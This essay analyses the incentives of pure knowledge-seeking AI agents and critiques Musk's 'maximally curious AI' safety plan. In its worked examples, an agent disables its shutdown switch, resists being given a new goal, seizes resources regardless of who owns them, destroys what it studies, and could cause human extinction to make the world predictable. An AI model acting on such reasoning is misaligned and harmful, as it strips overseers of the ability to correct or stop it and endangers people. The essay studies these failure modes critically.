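The proof for expected information gain is short. An agent that sees the original observation can work out what any program would have turned it into. So once the agent knows how the box works, the data-processing inequality implies that an altered observation can't carry more information about Θ than the original. A constant picture carries no information about Θ. The agent has no reason to avoid a program that only swaps red and green, because the swap loses no information.

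Orseau's intuitive explanation, in his 2013 interview with MIRI, was that the agent can't introduce new knowledge into the environment because it already knows whatever it would introduce. He suspected, but wasn't certain, that knowledge seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property. He added that one could well regard the 2011 agent's addiction to noise as self-delusion. Its 2013 successor doesn't have this addiction.

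The protection also depends on how the agent is built, although Ring and Orseau do not discuss this. Their knowledge seeker itself calculates the value of a history. Many curious programs instead compute the information gain separately and pass it to a reinforcement learning algorithm as a reward. If such a program could alter that number, it would be in the same position as the reward seeker. The argument also does not cover evidence that someone else has faked. If the agent's model class does not allow for deception, a forged observation can change its beliefs as much as a genuine one.

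### Staying switched on

Ring and Orseau next place the agent's program inside the environment, which can read and overwrite it. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement is a program that makes the box show zero forever. The reward seeker can get full reward for exactly as long as its program survives, so it behaves like an agent whose only goal is survival.

They argue that the knowledge seeker is different, because it must stay intact to learn but learns nothing merely by staying intact. It still tries to stop the environment from modifying it, and the danger of being modified makes it more timid.

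The strength of this motive has to be inferred from the goal, and the coin of unknown bias gives an example. With γ = 0.99, the agent expects a discounted 2.4 bits from tossing the coin. Suppose its operator may switch it off for good after the next step, and the agent can prevent this by spending the step on disabling the switch. That would delay all its learning by one step, which reduces the expected 2.4 bits by 1%, or 0.024 bits. If it tosses the coin instead, it risks losing the 2.1 bits it expects from later tosses. The agent therefore disables the switch if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above about 1.1%.

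The threshold hardly changes as the agent learns. After 10,000 tosses it is still about 1%, because the agent has far less to lose from a shutdown but also loses far less by delaying a step. The agent becomes indifferent to a shutdown only when it has nothing left to learn, for example if its whole world is a dial it has already read. It may take a fatal risk out of curiosity, as with the lever, but it has no such reason to accept a shutdown that teaches it nothing. The same reasoning applies when an operator wants to give the agent a new goal under which it would learn less.

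### Taking resources and breaking things

We can also only infer what a pure learner would take from its surroundings. Suppose it can toss a new coin at every step. With γ = 0.99, the value is about 28 bits, and a machine that tosses ten new coins at once would raise it to 279. The agent would spend up to 229 steps building the machine, even if it learned nothing in the meantime. If there is only one coin, tossing it ten times per step raises the value from 2.4 bits to about 4, and the agent would build the machine only if that took no more than about 50 steps.

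The more there is to learn, the more effort the agent will put into acquiring equipment or storage. It doesn't consider who owns the materials or what they were for. If it dismantled a house to build equipment, the only loss it would count is whatever it could still have learned from the house.

Some experiments destroy what they examine. Suppose that taking a beehive apart would give the agent 10 bits about its structure but kill the colony. Watching the bees would give it other information, 5 bits on the first day, 2.5 on the second and 5/n on the nth. If γ is 0.95 per day and there is nothing else to study, delaying the dissection by a day reduces its discounted value by 0.5 bits. The agent watches for nine days, because each of those days yields more than 0.5 bits, and then takes the hive apart.

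The goal does give the agent some reason to be gentle. If a scan could reveal the structure one day later and leave the bees alive, the agent would prefer it on the tenth day, because it would still expect to gain about 4 bits by watching them. But it would be protecting the bees as a source of information, so the protection would weaken as there was less left to learn from them.

### Can the agent change the answer?

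The agent's actions affect which evidence it sees, but they can't change Θ. Smashing the dial doesn't make its number easier to know. An agent that values certainty about the present state of the world, however, can change that state.

In the hall of slowly switching lamps, an agent that can only look never has more than about 20.6 bits of information about which lamps are on. Suppose there are a million lamps, and the agent has unlimited memory, a master switch that turns every lamp off for good, and a panel for setting each lamp as it likes. The table gives elementary calculations of what the agent would gain from using the switch and the panel.

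| What the agent values | Turning all the lamps off for good | Setting each lamp by a coin toss and recording the result |
|---|---|---|
| Information about a fixed Θ, such as how often lamps switch | 0 bits, and no more evidence | 0 bits from the setting itself |
| Certainty about which lamps are on (a million bits minus the remaining entropy) | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits at first |
| Mutual information between its memory and the lamps | 0 bits | 1,000,000 bits at first |

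If the agent values certainty, it does best by darkening the hall permanently. Rewarding mutual information with the present state removes that incentive, but the agent can then gain reward by filling the world with random facts and writing them down. The certainty reward that Fasel and colleagues used has the first problem wherever the agent can alter what it is uncertain about.

Orseau said in the MIRI interview that if knowledge seeking meant learning to predict every possible future, an agent could succeed by jumping into a trap where it would observe the same thing whatever it did. The knowledge-seeking agent assigns no value to such a move.

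A designer can sometimes make a changing fact into a fixed one by giving it a date. For example, the agent can't simplify the question of which lamps were on at noon yesterday by darkening the hall now. A future date doesn't fix the fact in this way, because the agent can still change which lamps will be on at noon tomorrow.

### A goal without a teacher

Orseau argued in 2011 for the autonomy of a pure learner. An agent that maximises reward depends on a teacher to define its tasks, so he considered it less than fully autonomous, unlike a knowledge seeker. A reward seeker also has to divide its time between exploring and using what it knows (exploitation). A knowledge seeker doesn't face this conflict because, as Orseau put it to MIRI, its exploration is exploitation.

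Ring and Orseau add that only one of the four agents they compare, the knowledge seeker, behaves as its designers intended when it can tamper with its own observations. They conclude that it may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad abilities like a person's.

Behaving as intended here means only that the agent stays interested in the real world, which can be bad for whatever it is interested in, as in the beehive example. The designer still makes the most important choices, including Θ, the prior and the discount factor. A teacher also can't use rewards to correct an agent that doesn't value them.

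### Would a maximally curious AI spare people?

Elon Musk publicly proposed a less formal version of this goal in July 2023, when he introduced his company xAI. Fortune (2023) reported that he planned to build an AGI whose overarching purpose was to try to understand the universe. Musk also presented curiosity as a safety measure, saying that a maximally curious AI would favour humanity because humanity is "much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming an AI with morality, which raises the question of whose morality to use and which he feared might produce an AI with the opposite values.

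The blogger Scott Alexander quoted these remarks in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He liked the aim but thought the plan would be dangerous if it worked. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he wrote, but their research usually harms the flies. An AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, or keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might learn what it wanted to know about happy people and then turn to something else. It might dissect a few thousand people and simulate the rest, or decide that intelligent lizards would be more interesting.

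Alexander also doubted that anyone could install the intended kind of curiosity. Training rewards behaviour that looks curious, and many different goals can produce it. An AI that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system might explore well at first but later empty the solar system, because an empty one is easy to know completely. An AI that valued complexity might replace people with random noise.

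An agent that seeks information about a fixed Θ, as defined earlier, has no use for noise whose probabilities it already knows, and emptying the solar system would only destroy its evidence. These two objections still apply to agents with other kinds of curiosity, which a careless designer or an imprecise training method could produce. The fruit flies are a problem even for the pure learner, for two reasons.

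Information about people can run out. Suppose that learning about human nature were like learning the bias of a coin, with one toss per person. A million people would provide 9.4 bits and eight billion would provide 15.8, so about 60% of the information would come from one person in 8,000. An agent with other uses for land and energy might keep only a sample of people. If it wanted to know about every person individually, each birth would bring something new, like a new coin. People would then have to compete with every other source of new facts. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that they would lose, because happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient way to produce truths.

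The other reason is that the agent can be interested in people without caring about them. Suppose it wants to measure the effect of a harmful diet. For a given number of people, the estimate is most precise if half of them get the diet (assuming equal variation in both groups). A study of 100 people in which 50 get the diet is as precise as a study of 278 people in which 28 get it. Someone who cared about the people might choose the larger study because it harms fewer of them. The pure learner has no reason to, and it would choose the smaller study if that left it more time or subjects for other experiments.

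Musk defended his argument in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that eliminating humanity would free the resources for only a tiny increase in the number of robots and would lose the information associated with humanity. The theory partly supports him. An agent learns less and less from repeated observations of the same kind of thing, so it would learn little from one more identical robot. Patel replied that an AI could make a million different varieties of robot. The agent would also still remember what it had already learned about people if they died, so it would lose only what it could still have learned.

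Musk also told Patel that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to know where humanity will go. But a powerful AI could decide the answer itself, as with the question of which lamps will be on tomorrow. If it valued certainty, the simplest way to know humanity's future would be to cause human extinction.

He made more modest claims in that interview than in 2023. He called the good outcome a probability rather than a certainty, and did not expect people to control something vastly more intelligent than themselves. When Patel objected that humans try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees to expand, Musk answered that humans have made protected zones for them. He also said he would tell Grok, xAI's model, not to forget to expand human consciousness. That instruction would be unnecessary if curiosity guaranteed the result. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's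 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, called Musk's ideas about setting goals for AI "confused at best".

Grok's behaviour is weak evidence about whether a pure learner would be safe, because xAI trains Grok, a language model, to answer questions and solve problems rather than to maximise information gain. According to the book's supplement, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI had instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. This supports Alexander's point that developers can't reliably install the goal they have in mind. Musk nevertheless described Grok in terms similar to a pure learner in January 2026, when he wrote that its goals were eternal curiosity about the deeper truth and an appreciation of beauty, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Breaks His Silence on the Terminator Style Threats*.

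That October, he repeated the 2023 argument in an interview with Walter Isaacson. In the edited Chinese translation, Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he says that a curious AI would naturally regard human civilisation as a valuable sample and would probably watch people from a distance, as people watch chimpanzees in a reserve. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’* reports that he joked in the same interview, "I hope AI is nice to us."

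In an interview released on December 1, 2026, Musk suggested that resilient humans could serve as a safeguard if digital intelligence proved fragile, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most*. This reason for keeping people doesn't depend on their being interesting. A pure learner could accept it, since a backup that might repair it would protect its future learning, but only while people were the best backup available.

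Musk also recalled a different goal that someone had proposed at an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico years earlier. In Huxiu's translation, the AI would maximise humanity's overall freedom of action, as long as nobody used that freedom to harm others. The closest measure that researchers use for curious agents is empowerment, calculated for people instead of for the agent. An AI with that goal would have a reason to preserve people's options even after it had nothing more to learn from them.
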